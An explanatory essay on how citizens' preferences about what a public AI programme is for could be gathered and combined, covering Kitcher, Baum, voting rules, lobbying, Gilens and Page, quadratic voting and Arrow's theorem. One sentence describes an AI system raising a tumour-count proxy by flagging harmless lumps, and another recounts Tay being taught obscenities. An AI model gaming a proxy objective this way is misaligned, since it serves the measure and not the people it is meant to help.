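# Using AI to find out what citizens want technology to be for, and whose values it then optimises

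## What does it mean for citizens to choose what a technology is for?

Public participation in technology policy means letting the people who will live with a technology help decide what it should do. Governments have long used elections, hearings and surveys for this. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now also interview citizens, summarise thousands of comments, draft statements a divided group might accept, and predict how people would vote. How useful these systems are depends partly on what kind of choice citizens are making.

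Suppose a country sets aside enough money, computers and researchers for a public AI programme to pursue one main purpose well. The health ministry wants the programme to find treatments and read scans. The labour ministry wants it to create jobs and retrain people who have lost theirs, and the defence ministry wants it to protect networks and borders. An *end* is what a technology is for, so the candidate ends here are medicine, jobs and security. Whatever serves the end, from the chips to the training data, is a *means*.

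Engineers can estimate which projects will probably work, how long they will take and what they will cost. But even if they agreed on every figure, including the years of healthy life, the number of steady jobs and the drop in the risk of a crippling cyberattack, the country still would not know what to do. The figures come in three different units, and no measurement can establish how much of one is worth how much of another. A citizen can therefore put security first without making a technical mistake. In *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science*, the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher (2013) takes much the same view of research in general, holding that there is "no outside source of value" that could rank the questions for us.

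Ends and means can't always be separated. A citizen may drop the jobs option on learning that it has little chance of working, and a technical setting can involve a choice of ends. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a self-driving car. Driving faster saves the passengers time but creates more pollution for everyone else, and one study he cites found a 13 per cent variation in energy efficiency per mile depending on how engineers program the car. Whoever writes the default setting is choosing between the interests of the passengers and those of everyone else, but may see the choice as purely technical.

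A citizen who ranks medicine above security and security above jobs has a *preference*. She may state it or show it by a choice, or a model may predict it. *Aggregation* turns millions of such rankings into one decision by a fixed rule, such as counting first choices. In *deliberation*, which comes before the count, people exchange reasons and some of them change their rankings. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, distinguish democratic deliberation from "mere preference aggregation" partly because it allows for such changes.

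If the country chooses medicine, someone must give the AI system an *objective*, the quantity it will maximise. "Health" is too vague to maximise, so the objective will almost certainly be a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as the number of tumours found. A system can raise that number by flagging harmless lumps, which does nothing for health.

A decision has *legitimacy* when even those who disagree with it have reason to accept it. An unemployed machinist who wanted the jobs programme has some reason to accept the medical one if he got a fair hearing, but much less if the minister's family stands to profit from it. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which citizens accepted unfavourable outcomes more readily when they believed the process had been fair and inclusive.

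### Who sets the ends when nobody asks

Most technologies get their purposes without a public vote. Firms choose which products to make, investors choose which firms to back, buyers choose some products over others, and ministries fund what their ministers can defend.

Drug research shows how much this can decide. Reiss and Kitcher (2009), in *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, describe pharmaceutical companies looking for the projects with the largest expected return. They offer a crude test of which diseases such companies will ignore. Let *N* be the number of sufferers and *x* the dollars an average sufferer could pay each year. Companies will pass over the disease if

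*N* × *x* < 800,000,000,

where 800 million dollars was a common estimate of the cost of developing one drug. At ten dollars a head, a disease could afflict almost 80 million people and still fail the test. In the figures for 2001 that they reproduce, research funding came to about 102 dollars for every year of healthy life lost to diabetes and about 6 dollars for every year lost to malaria. Those numbers are a quarter of a century old and should not stand in for present budgets, but the mechanism does not depend on the date. Nobody voted to value a year lost to diabetes at some sixteen times a year lost to malaria. A rule that follows expected revenue weighs people by what they can pay, and the ratio came out of that.

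Public funding does not guarantee anything better. Kitcher describes national research agendas as negotiated between policymakers who answer to powerful constituencies and scientists who want to pursue the questions that fascinate them. In social media, the business model set the default purpose, without anyone having to decide that public conversation should serve advertisers. Enríquez and colleagues write that the platforms evolved to maximise engagement for advertising revenue.

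By default, people get some say in what technology is for through markets. Prices carry information about what people want, and no central office could collect all of it. *AI + Democracy* (Siddarth, 2025) counts taking part in fair markets as one of the two main ways people now have agency, along with democratic politics. Siddarth runs the Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public input on AI. But the say people get by default grows with their money and position. Leaving the AI programme to the market or to the strongest ministry is therefore a choice of values, and one that nobody has had to defend. *Scientific Research* (Kitcher, 2007) finds both of the usual answers to who should govern research inadequate: the autonomy of scientists and faith in market forces.

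### What informed citizens would choose

Kitcher first gave his own answer, *well-ordered science*, in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). A research agenda is well-ordered if informed representatives of all points of view would choose it after deliberating together.

*Regarding scientific significance* (Magnus, 2008) describes the imagined procedure. People arrive with their own preferences, learn what the others want, and recognise that everyone has an equal right to pursue their aspirations. They then vote on a list of priorities. Experts work out which projects could serve those priorities, giving their best estimates and admitting where they are uncertain or disagree. The group considers the costs, benefits and ethical problems of each possible agenda, then votes on which agenda to pursue. Once the research is done, the group decides how to apply and spread the results.

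In the AI programme, a delegate who came to argue for security would hear from one whose region has no hospital. Both might learn from the engineers that the most useful job-matching tools need only a small part of the budget. They could end with a mixed plan that none of them had in mind at the start.

Kitcher's standard requires only that the outcome match the one this meeting would have reached, so nobody has to hold the meeting. Magnus remarks that a benevolent central office might conceivably be the best way to get that outcome. The standard is therefore democratic in an unusual sense, since a country could in principle meet it without consulting any citizens.

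It also differs from a referendum. Kitcher calls a policy that simply follows people's untutored preferences "vulgar democracy", and thinks scientists are right to fear the tyranny of ignorance it could bring. In *Science's Social Responsibility*, a 2002 review of Kitcher's book in Issues in Science and Technology, Dale Jamieson places well-ordered science between vulgar democracy and elitism, in which the scientific establishment or its funders decide. In the practical version, which Kitcher calls enlightened democracy, groups that represent every segment of society decide after scientists have tutored them. A reviewer in American Scientist thought this would seem reasonable mainly to people who had never tried to explain science to nonscientists. *Varieties of Democracy in Science Policy*, by contrast, argues that Kitcher's case against vulgar democracy is invalid on both of his characterisations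 of it. Tutoring also gives power to the tutors. It is supposed to remove only identifiable factual errors, but where experts disagree about how likely a cyberattack is, the choice of expert could settle the vote.

The objection that does the most damage, I would say if the matter were one of taste, is harder to dodge than these.

In *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, Larroulet Philippi (2019) argues that nobody can know what Kitcher's ideal deliberators would choose, so the ideal gives no benchmark for judging a real agenda. He compares it with John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Rawls made the problem as simple as he could by having his choosers all want the same basic goods and pick from a short list, yet philosophers still dispute what they would pick. Kitcher's deliberators have a harder task,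 because they bring every perspective in the world, including those of people not yet born, and must produce a complete list of projects with a level of support for each.

Kitcher claims that citizens deliberating under his ideal would adopt a "fair-share" principle for medicine: where diseases are about equally tractable, research money should be divided in proportion to the suffering each one causes. Larroulet Philippi replies that they might just as well favour the worst-off patients, or spend equally on easy and hard diseases because nobody deserves to have the hard one. Nothing in the ideal rules out these alternatives. A principle for dividing money among diseases also doesn't help to compare medicine with education or cosmology, or, in the present case, with jobs and security.

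A *mini-public* is a group of citizens chosen by lot to resemble the population. Larroulet Philippi thinks no real mini-public could reveal what fully informed citizens want, because no actual group represents every interest, understands every line of research and devotes itself to the wishes of others. An AI system that claimed to predict what such citizens want would face the same difficulty, since there would be no observed verdict to check its prediction against.

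The objection seems right about well-ordered science as a benchmark. It is weaker against Kitcher's practical advice, which is to survey what science can do, survey human needs without leaving out poor countries, and have a small, representative, tutored group weigh the two. One can defend such a group because its procedure is fair and its members are informed, without claiming that it has found the answer ideal deliberators would give, but this defence depends on the details of the procedure.

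### Three decisions before any count

Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, writes about AI that acts on society's combined ethical views. He argues that society has no single combined view for a machine to discover. The result depends on three decisions: whose views count (*standing*), how the designers find out what those views are (*measurement*) and how they combine them (*aggregation*).

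Standing determines whose preferences count. The obvious choice for a national AI programme is to give standing to adult citizens. This excludes children, though about a quarter of the world's population was under 15 when Baum wrote, and future generations, who will live with whatever the programme builds. If future generations have no standing at the outset, Baum expects their interests to get little consideration later, because people tend to value the future less than the present. Kitcher's ideal includes both foreigners and descendants, so a national ballot limited to adult citizens doesn't meet it.

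Baum's best evidence that the method of measurement matters is a review of 41 studies of how people weigh present gains and losses against future ones. The discount rates ranged from minus 6 per cent, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which the future does not matter at all. Some of the spread reflected what people were weighing, such as money or health, but much of it appeared to come from the method of measurement. A medical programme that produces benefits in thirty years could be favoured under one method and firmly rejected under another.

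Asking people what they value and watching what they do can also give different answers about the same person. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from her answers to a questionnaire will save energy. Either answer could be called her "true" view. One solution is to measure what she would want after careful reflection, which is close to the purpose of Kitcher's tutoring. Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's values. Some philosophers have reasoned that humanity should stop having children, and groups that deliberate can fall into groupthink.

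Combining citizens' preferences means deciding whether to count how many people hold each preference or how strongly they hold it. If 60 per cent of citizens mildly prefer medicine and 10 per cent strongly prefer security, a rule that lets the 10 per cent win needs some way to compare strength of feeling between people. Letting the most active participants decide is also a rule, even if nobody chose it. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities. Baum thinks one vote per person might have worked better for Tay, though he notes that equal votes can let a majority trample a minority, and voting theory sets limits on what any rule can achieve.

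Designers cannot avoid these choices by leaving them to the AI system. Any process for deciding who votes must begin with some set of voters. Women in the United States, for example, first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Baum concludes that consulting society at most reduces how far designers impose their own views, and he thinks this weakens the case for doing it. The reduction may be worth more than he allows. A ministry that publishes its electorate, questionnaire and counting rule before the answers come in has less control over the result than one that just announces that the programme will serve security. It can still influence the result through those three choices, but critics can examine them.

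Even a careful consultation may change nothing. Siddarth says that her own organisation's exercises were voluntary, and that public input does little to constrain power because the people who give it rarely have leverage.

People have proposed four roles for AI in this process. An *AI mediator* drafts statements for people who disagree, looking for wording that most of them can accept. A *large language model* (LLM), an AI system that has learned from text to read, write and converse, can summarise thousands of comments for officials and other citizens. An *agent representative* argues, negotiates or votes on behalf of one person. Developers can also train an AI system on the preferences people have expressed, as they already do in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), where the system learns to score highly on a model of human judgements.

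## Whose wishes count under one person, one vote, and under the alternatives?

A government can use an AI mediator or a good summary of comments to learn what its citizens want, but it still needs a rule for how much weight to give each citizen's wishes.

In a hypothetical country of 100 citizens with a single pot of AI money, 55 want to spend it on medicine and 45 on consumer services, such as shopping assistants. Here nobody disputes who belongs to the electorate, though in real life people do. Medicine has a majority, but it loses under several ordinary rules even though nobody changes their mind.

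### Equal votes on the issue itself

*One person, one vote* gives every member of the electorate the same weight. If the 100 citizens vote directly on the AI money, medicine wins 55 to 45. Strength of feeling affects the result only through turnout. If eleven lukewarm medicine supporters stay at home, services win 45 to 44.

The best-known defence of giving votes equal weight comes from a dispute over Alabama's legislature. In 1961 the state still used voting districts that were half a century old, although much of its population had moved to the cities. According to the radio series Hearing Voices, rural counties with a quarter of the people controlled both houses, and Birmingham residents sued because their votes counted a sixteenth as much as rural ones. The US Supreme Court sided with them in 1964. The National Constitution Center's *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964) quotes Chief Justice Earl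 Warren's summary of the principle: "Legislators represent people, not trees or acres."

Anyone who wants unequal weights has to explain to the people of Birmingham why they count for less, and it is hard to think of an explanation they ought to accept. Equal votes also spare the state from judging whose wishes are wiser or deeper. But American practice is inconsistent. Each state has two US senators, so Wyoming's roughly 600,000 people elect as many as California's 39 million. The Court refused to let the states copy that arrangement because, according to the Rose Institute's *Reynolds v. Sims*, the needs behind the Senate did not apply to the states.

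The usual objection to voting directly on issues is that few citizens have time to study each one, but the campaign before the vote matters too. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) values votes that citizens themselves initiate, because they can act as safety valves when parliaments stop listening. But he expects generative AI to make such votes cheaper and more frequent, since it can draft the law, run the signature drive and tailor the message to each voter. He imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI-run campaign gets a mass deportation law onto the ballot within weeks. Invented mothers and retired soldiers argue for it in thousands of online forums, and it passes with 58 per cent. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how likely this is, but it shows how officials can count every ballot once while influence over what voters believe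 belongs to whoever paid for the campaign.

### Elected representatives

The 100 citizens are now divided into five districts of 20, each electing one legislator by majority. In two districts, all 20 people want medicine. In each of the other three, 5 people want medicine and 15 want services.

Medicine still has 20 + 20 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 55 supporters, but services win three seats to two. The districts are equal in size, so *Reynolds* offers no remedy. Medicine's supporters live too close together, and most of their votes are cast in districts they would have won anyway. In the extreme case, 33 citizens could defeat 67 by winning a bare majority of 11 in each of three districts. Proportional representation would avoid this outcome by giving parties seats in line with their share of the national vote.

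Strong preferences can count for more when citizens elect representatives than in a direct vote. A citizen who cares about AI money above everything else can choose a candidate on that issue alone. A legislator who cares mainly about farm policy may also support medicine in return for help with a farm bill. But each candidate stands for a bundle of positions, so a medicine supporter who chooses a pro-services candidate because of taxes has in effect voted for services.

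So far the legislators have acted as *delegates*, who vote as their constituents wish. A *trustee* uses her own judgement about what is good for them. When Edmund Burke was elected to Parliament for Bristol in 1774, his colleague had just told the voters that his will should give way to theirs. Burke refused to promise the same in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. He told them that a representative owes his constituents his judgement as well as his hard work, and betrays them if he gives up that judgement to their opinion. He thought binding instructions made no sense because they settle the matter before the discussion and leave the decision to people who may be three hundred miles from the arguments. Burke acted on this principle, which caused so much discontent in Bristol that in 1780 he withdrew from the poll and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham.

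Burke makes a concession in the speech that matters for choosing ends. He says that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will ought to prevail, but he denies that it is, because legislation calls for reason and judgement. Hanna Pitkin takes up this distinction in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), still the standard philosophical treatment. She observes that writers who think political questions have correct answers tend to favour trustees, while those who see them as matters of preference tend to favour delegates. She thinks most political questions fall somewhere between, so representatives should act in their constituents' interests and be free to use their own judgement, but should not be constantly at odds with their constituents' wishes, and owe them a good reason when they go against those wishes.

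On this account, a legislator has a strong claim to use her own judgement about which cancer-screening project is likely to work, and a weaker claim to use it about whether medicine matters more than shopping. Burke's objection to deciding before the discussion still has some force on the second question. A delegate who has promised to vote for services can't change her vote when she learns in the debate that the country has no stroke unit outside the capital.

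### Interest groups

People also act through unions, trade associations, patients' charities and churches. *Pluralists* hold that bargaining among such groups is how democracies really work, and is mostly a good thing. David Truman argued in *The Governmental Process* (1951) that people with a shared interest tend to organise when a change threatens them, and that this possibility restrains officials even before they do. He also argued that because most people belong to several groups, no one group can push too far without upsetting some of its own members. Robert Dahl, in *Who Governs?* (1961), studied decisions about schools, urban redevelopment and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. He found that different people had influence in each, and that those who lacked one resource, such as money, often had another, such as numbers.

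This system gives weight to organised groups, and strength of feeling counts for a great deal because people who care will give up their free time to take part. Groups also last, which helps them reach compromises. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) follows the dispute over the algorithm that allocates donor kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the dispute at first, then had to make room for patients and donor families. After a decade, the participants arrived at a formula that most could accept, though few would have chosen it at the outset.

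Mancur Olson attacked the pluralists' main assumption in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Sharing an interest, he argued, does not give people a reason to organise. Return to the 100 citizens and suppose these are the gains from winning:

| Who | Number | Gain per person (euros) | Total gain (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine supporters | 55 | 100 | 5,500 |
| Owners of consumer-service firms | 5 | 800 | 4,000 |
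| Other services supporters | 40 | 10 | 400 |

Medicine has more supporters and the larger total stake, 5,500 euros against 4,400. Suppose an effective lobbying campaign costs 500 euros. If all the medicine supporters gave 10 euros each, they would raise 550 and could each gain 100. But each supporter gets the benefit whether or not she gives, and one missing contribution makes almost no difference. She does better to keep her 10 euros and hope that others pay, but if enough supporters reason this way, there is no campaign.

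An owner is in a different position. He could pay the whole 500 himself and still come out 300 ahead. In general, a member has reason to act alone when

*gain to that member* > *cost of the whole campaign*,

and a group with such a member is likely to get what it wants. Each owner would of course prefer that another one paid, but five people can meet for lunch and notice who hasn't contributed. Large groups do organise when they can offer something that only members receive. Olson called these *selective incentives*. A patients' association might run an advice line for members and lobby with what is left of their fees.

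If cheap AI cut the cost of a campaign from 500 euros to 50, a single medicine supporter would have reason to pay for one herself. But the owners' costs would fall too, and they could spend the savings on a bigger campaign or on better AI agents to lobby for them. The same fall in costs that would make Altman's ballot initiatives cheap could make Olson's missing medicine campaign possible. It would help neglected majorities organise, but it would also help well-funded groups pass themselves off as majorities.

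### Do average citizens have any influence?

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, tries to measure whose wishes become policy. Gilens and his team had collected national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular policy change. For 1,779 of these questions, Gilens and Page estimated support among middle-income Americans (the 50th percentile) and affluent Americans (the 90th). They also recorded the positions of the main interest groups and checked whether the change happened within four years.

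Their method was *multiple regression*, which estimates how closely the outcome follows one group's wishes when the wishes of the others stay fixed. Bashir (2015), in a critical review of the study, reprints the central estimates:

| Whose preferences | Estimated effect, taken alone | Estimated effect, with all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
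| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

When Gilens and Page's model considers average citizens alone, they appear to have plenty of influence. Once it also includes affluent citizens and organised groups, the estimated influence of average citizens almost disappears, while the other two groups keep most of theirs. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens got what they wanted when the affluent or organised groups also wanted it. Newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page had not used that word for their finding.

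Critics replied that the rich and the middle class seldom want different things. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the same 1,779 policies and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 89.6 per cent of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle class 87, a split of 53 to 47 per cent that could easily be chance.

In the 185 cases, changes that the rich favoured and the middle opposed went through 37 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for changes that the middle favoured and the rich opposed. The middle's record looks better in the overall count because they more often wanted things to stay as they were, and American institutions make it easier to block a law than to pass one. Branham and colleagues found that the poor did worse than either group, mainly because the middle and the rich blocked policies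 the poor wanted. The rich did not always use their wins to push policy to the right. One of the changes they carried against the middle was wider access to the abortion pill RU-486.

Bashir also argues that the model understates the influence of average citizens. The raw correlation between middle-income and affluent support is 0.94, so their effects are hard to separate. In his simulations, the true effect of average citizens was about 0.4, more than half that of the elites, but he reports that the method estimated it as near zero in over 20 per cent of trials.

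Gilens's reply to Bashir is convincing. Bashir kept only the 5 per cent or so of his simulated datasets in which each group's effect, taken alone, was close to the real study's figure, and this lowered the average estimate for ordinary citizens to 0.11. When Gilens ran the simulation without that filter, and without first reducing the outcome to yes or no, fewer than 1 per cent of the estimates were near zero. A high correlation makes estimates less precise, but does not by itself push them towards zero.

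The more troublesome criticism concerns what the estimates mean. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns asks what would happen if politicians followed only one income group. Suppose 72 per cent of middle-income people want more money for schools and 52 per cent want a higher minimum wage, compared with 60 and 40 per cent of the affluent. The groups differ by 12 points on each policy, yet both put schools first, so a politician who followed either group would start with the same bill. In the real data, even where support differed by more than 10 points, the correlation between the two groups' support was 0.68. Enns calls the result *coincidental representation*, because middle-income people get roughly the policies they would have got if politicians had been following them.

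That should reassure people more about outcomes than about power. A group that gets its way only because others want the same thing has no protection if they change their minds.

Researchers who study policy responsiveness often look only at policies on which the income groups differ. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*, Enns (2026) argues that this choice introduced *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern present within each part of the data weakens, disappears or reverses in the data as a whole.

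Some invented figures show how this could happen here. Among policies the rich like more than the middle do, suppose 30 per cent pass when 40 per cent of the middle support them, and 50 per cent pass when 60 per cent do. Among policies the middle like more, suppose 10 per cent pass when 60 per cent of the middle support them, and 30 per cent pass when 80 per cent do. In both sets, a 20-point rise in middle-class support goes with a 20-point rise in the pass rate. If we pool the two sets in equal numbers, the pass rate is 30 per cent at every level of support, which makes the middle look powerless when they are not. They are still at a disadvantage in this example, because at the same level of middle-class support, a policy passes far more often if the rich like it more than the middle do.

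Part of the dispute is over how literally to take the original claim. In the blog exchange *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens"?* (2026), the blogger suggests that people have always understood "politicians listen to the rich" as a relative statement. Enns replies that much of the coverage takes it literally, which would mean the public can do nothing. Enns adds that there is no evidence policymakers ignore average citizens or even the poorest group.

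Evidence from other countries favours the relative reading. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2024) compared public opinion with policy across a broad group of countries and found a slight advantage for the rich. PoliticsHome's *The professor will see you now* reports that in Europe the differences between countries were larger than those between rich and poor within them, and that neither economic inequality, campaign finance rules, union membership nor turnout explained why.

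The data therefore suggest that the affluent have a modest advantage, not that average citizens have no influence. Two gaps in the data matter for AI policy. First, someone at the 90th percentile is a well-paid professional, not the owner of a technology firm, and ordinary polls reach too few very rich people to measure what they want. Second, the data cover only questions that pollsters thought worth asking, which would rarely include which AI projects a ministry funds. Olson's five owners should have the most influence on decisions like that, which get little public attention.

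### Markets

A market weights people's wishes by the money they spend. Suppose each medicine supporter has 200 euros to spend, each services supporter has 300, and the AI money follows the spending. Services win, because they attract 45 × 300 = 13,500 euros and medicine attracts 55 × 200 = 11,000.

If everyone had 200 euros, medicine would have won by 11,000 euros to 9,000. Services would win once its supporters had more than about 244 euros each, even if they wanted services no more than before.

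Defenders of markets can fairly object that the example requires a single choice for everyone, which markets were designed to avoid. Milton Friedman pointed out in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that in a market each person can choose the colour of his tie and get it, whereas in a vote the minority has to wear what the majority picked. If the 100 citizens were buying separate products, 55 could buy medicine and 45 could buy services, and nobody would lose. Buyers can also show how much they want something by giving up something else for it.

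The defence works well for ties but less well for a public research programme, which has to choose its projects for everybody. People also benefit from a medical discovery whether or not they paid for it, so they have the same reason to hold back as Olson's medicine supporters. And what people will pay depends on how much money they have as well as how much they care. A parent who spends her last 200 euros on a child's treatment may want it far more than someone who spends 300 on a shopping assistant wants that, but the shopping assistant counts as the stronger demand in the market. Drug research that follows expected revenue neglects malaria for the same reason.

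### Citizens chosen by lot

In a mini-public, only the people drawn by lot have a direct say, though everyone had an equal chance of being drawn. Members who feel strongly can try to persuade the others, but each member has one vote at the end.

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, has run one version, the *Deliberative Poll*, since the 1990s. The organisers survey a random sample of the population and invite its members to spend a weekend together. Participants read balanced briefing papers, discuss them in small groups with moderators, and question experts from opposing sides. They then answer the survey again. Fishkin takes the second set of answers as evidence of what the whole public would think if it had the time and information.

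Hélène Landemore would give such bodies real power. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she argues that elections favour the ambitious and well connected, and that a legislature chosen by lot would look more like the country. She thinks it would also reach better decisions, because people from different backgrounds notice different problems. Some places in the United States have begun to use the method for AI. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) mentions a civic assembly in Snohomish and a set of panels in Utah. Rose, who used to work on governance at Meta, wants the public to set values and priorities and experts to carry them out, which is close to the division between ends and means.

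How well a panel reflects the public depends heavily on its size. If organisers draw 11 people at random from the 100 citizens, the panel will start with a majority for services more than a third of the time. In a large country with the same 55–45 split, a panel of 101 gets the wrong majority about 16 per cent of the time and a panel of 501 about 1 per cent. These figures assume that everyone invited comes. In practice most people decline, and organisers can correct for age, sex and region more easily than for an interest in politics.

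Deliberation can change the majority. If the arguments for services persuade 6 of the 55 medicine supporters, services win 51 to 49, and that may be a better-informed choice. But it is hard to justify to the 55 per cent outside the room who favour medicine and have not heard those arguments. Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), objects that giving a mini-public the power to decide requires everyone else to defer blindly. Fishkin's own description points to the difficulty, since the more the weekend changes participants' minds, the less they resemble the public they came from. This is a strong reason to limit a mini-public to advising or putting a proposal on the ballot, but a weaker reason not to hold one at all.

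### The minority that cares more

If each of the 55 medicine supporters would instead gain 10 euros from winning, and each of the 45 services supporters 100 euros, medicine would still win an equal vote. The total gain would be 550 euros, whereas choosing services would have brought 4,500. Has the majority wronged the minority?

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Dahl considered a majority that barely cares about an issue and a minority that cares intensely. He doubted that any constitutional rule could resolve the conflict between them. No one can observe strength of feeling directly, and people have reason to exaggerate it once it earns them votes. A rule that gave more weight to intense preferences would also favour fanatics and people who want a great deal because they are used to expensive things.

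A single defeat over spending does not seem to wrong the 45 people who supported services. They had the same say as everyone else, they could try to persuade people, and they may win next year. Losing becomes a wrong if the same 45 people lose on every issue, year after year, because an equal vote is then worth very little to them. Even a first defeat can be a wrong if it takes away something no majority should be able to take, such as their freedom of religion. Extra votes are a poor remedy in that case, because people may still be too few, or too tired, to outvote anyone, while a right would protect them anyway.

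Between these cases lie many ordinary decisions in which it would be useful to know how much people care. *Quadratic voting*, which the economist Glen Weyl and others have promoted, is an attempt to find out by charging for votes. Anyone may buy as many as they like, at a cost that rises with the square of the number:

*cost of v votes* = *v*².

Under the quadratic rule, one vote costs 1 euro, two cost 4 and eight cost 64. The organisers share the proceeds among all the voters. If votes had a flat price, the people who cared most or had the most money would buy many votes and outvote everyone else. With quadratic pricing, each extra vote costs more than the last, roughly 2*v* euros for somebody who already has *v*. A sensible voter keeps buying until the next vote would cost more than it is worth to her.

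Using the gains from the lobbying example, suppose everyone believes that one more vote raises their side's chance of winning by 2 percentage points. A medicine supporter with 100 euros at stake values a vote at 2 euros, so she buys one. An owner with 800 euros at stake values a vote at 16 euros and buys eight. The other services supporters each have 10 euros at stake and buy a tenth of a vote, if the system allows fractions. Medicine gets 55 votes and services get 5 × 8 + 40 × 0.1 = 44. These totals are in the same proportion as the total stakes of 5,500 and 4,400 euros, because the formula is designed to make votes rise in line with how much each person stands to gain. The owners can express their stronger interest, but each pays 64 times as much as a medicine supporter for eight times as many votes.

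The proportion holds only if voters have similar beliefs about how much a vote matters, and few people have any idea. The objection from unequal wealth is more serious. Suppose the five owners grow richer, and each is now willing to pay 1,100 euros for the same victory because he will miss the money less. Each buys 11 votes instead of eight, although nobody's needs have changed, and services win 59 to 55. Charging the square of the number of votes makes wealth less powerful than it is in an ordinary market, but doesn't remove its influence.

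One remedy is to give everyone the same number of tokens, usable only for voting, to spread over several issues. Democrats in the Colorado House did this in 2019, using 100 tokens each to rank the bills they wanted to fund. A legislator could put all her tokens on one bill and give it 10 votes, or put 25 on each of four bills and give each of them 5. Wealth no longer counts, and the tokens show what matters most to each person among the issues listed. They can't show whether one person cares more than another, because everybody has the same 100 to spend. This method also rewards cheating, because the number of votes is the square root of the tokens spent. One person who spends 64 tokens gets 8 votes, but 64 people who spend one token each, or one person who does so through 64 false identities, get 64 votes.

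## Can many people's preferences be combined into one goal?

When the 100 citizens chose between medicine and consumer services, different rules gave different winners, but there was always a majority to point to. With three options there may not be one. Suppose the same citizens rank medicine, jobs and security as ends for the public AI programme:

| Citizens | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
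|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Medicine | Jobs | Security |
| 33 | Jobs | Security | Medicine |
| 32 | Security | Medicine | Jobs |

Medicine beats jobs by 67 to 33, and jobs beat security by 68 to 32, yet security beats medicine by 65 to 35.

A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who described cycles like this one in 1785. No option qualifies here, because whatever the country chooses, about two-thirds of its citizens would prefer one particular alternative.

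Whoever sets the order of voting can exploit this. If medicine faces jobs first and the winner then faces security, security wins. If the first vote is instead between jobs and security, medicine wins, and if it is between security and medicine, jobs win. In each case the chair can truthfully say that a large majority backed the result in the final vote.

If every voter were equally likely to hold any ranking, a large electorate would have no Condorcet winner about 9 per cent of the time with three options and almost half the time with ten. This suggests that a long list of possible ends is more likely than a short one to leave no winner, but the figures don't predict how often cycles happen in practice, because real opinions aren't random.

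### Why two options are easier

With two options there can be no cycle, and in 1952 Kenneth May published a good argument that majority voting is the only fair rule. He wanted a rule that always gives a result, even if the result is a tie, and that treats all citizens alike and both options alike. He also required that if the options are tied and one citizen switches to medicine, medicine should win.

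Only majority rule meets all these conditions, and the proof is short. If all citizens count alike, only the totals matter. When 50 want medicine and 50 want jobs, swapping the names of the options leaves the totals unchanged, so the result has to be a tie. If one person then switches from jobs to medicine, medicine wins, and further switches to medicine can't change that.

This is strong support for one person, one vote on a yes-or-no question. It doesn't prove that the majority is right, and it doesn't account for how strongly people feel or who chose the two options. A ballot offering only medicine and jobs would give medicine a two-thirds majority without showing that 65 citizens prefer security to medicine.

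### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps a cleverer rule could handle three options. Earlier writers had proposed rules and looked for their faults. Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student, began with the properties a good rule should have and asked which rules had them. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) uses, his conditions are these:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works whatever rankings the citizens hand in.
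- **Social ordering:** the result is a ranking from best to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every citizen puts medicine above jobs, so does the collective ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no citizen whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of medicine and jobs depends only on how each citizen ranks those two, and not on where anyone puts security.

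Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails to produce an ordering, as the cycle shows. Counting first choices fails independence. On the rankings above, it puts medicine first with 35 votes and security last with 32. If four of the jobs supporters move security from second place to first, security beats medicine with 36 votes, though nobody has changed how they rank security against medicine.

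Arrow's explanation of why the conditions clash in general relies on the idea of a *decisive* group. A group is decisive if the collective ranking puts one option above another whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else thinks. The Pareto condition makes the group of all 100 citizens decisive. Arrow argues that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.

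Suppose the 35 and the 33 are decisive together. They all put jobs above security, so the collective ranking must too. If it also puts medicine above security, the 35 have got their way against the other 65. If it doesn't, security is at least level with medicine, so jobs are above medicine and the 33 have got their way against the other 67.

Suppose the 35 won. By independence, they will win on medicine against security whenever citizens divide over that pair in the same way, because no other preferences may count. Now suppose the 35 rank medicine first, security second and jobs third, while everyone else puts security first and orders the other two as they please. The combined ranking puts medicine above security because the 35 win on that pair, and security above jobs because everyone agrees on that. It must therefore put medicine above jobs, even if the other 65 citizens all disagree.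 Similar steps cover every other pair, so the 35 are decisive on their own. Splitting them in two and repeating the argument eventually leaves a single decisive citizen, who is a dictator.

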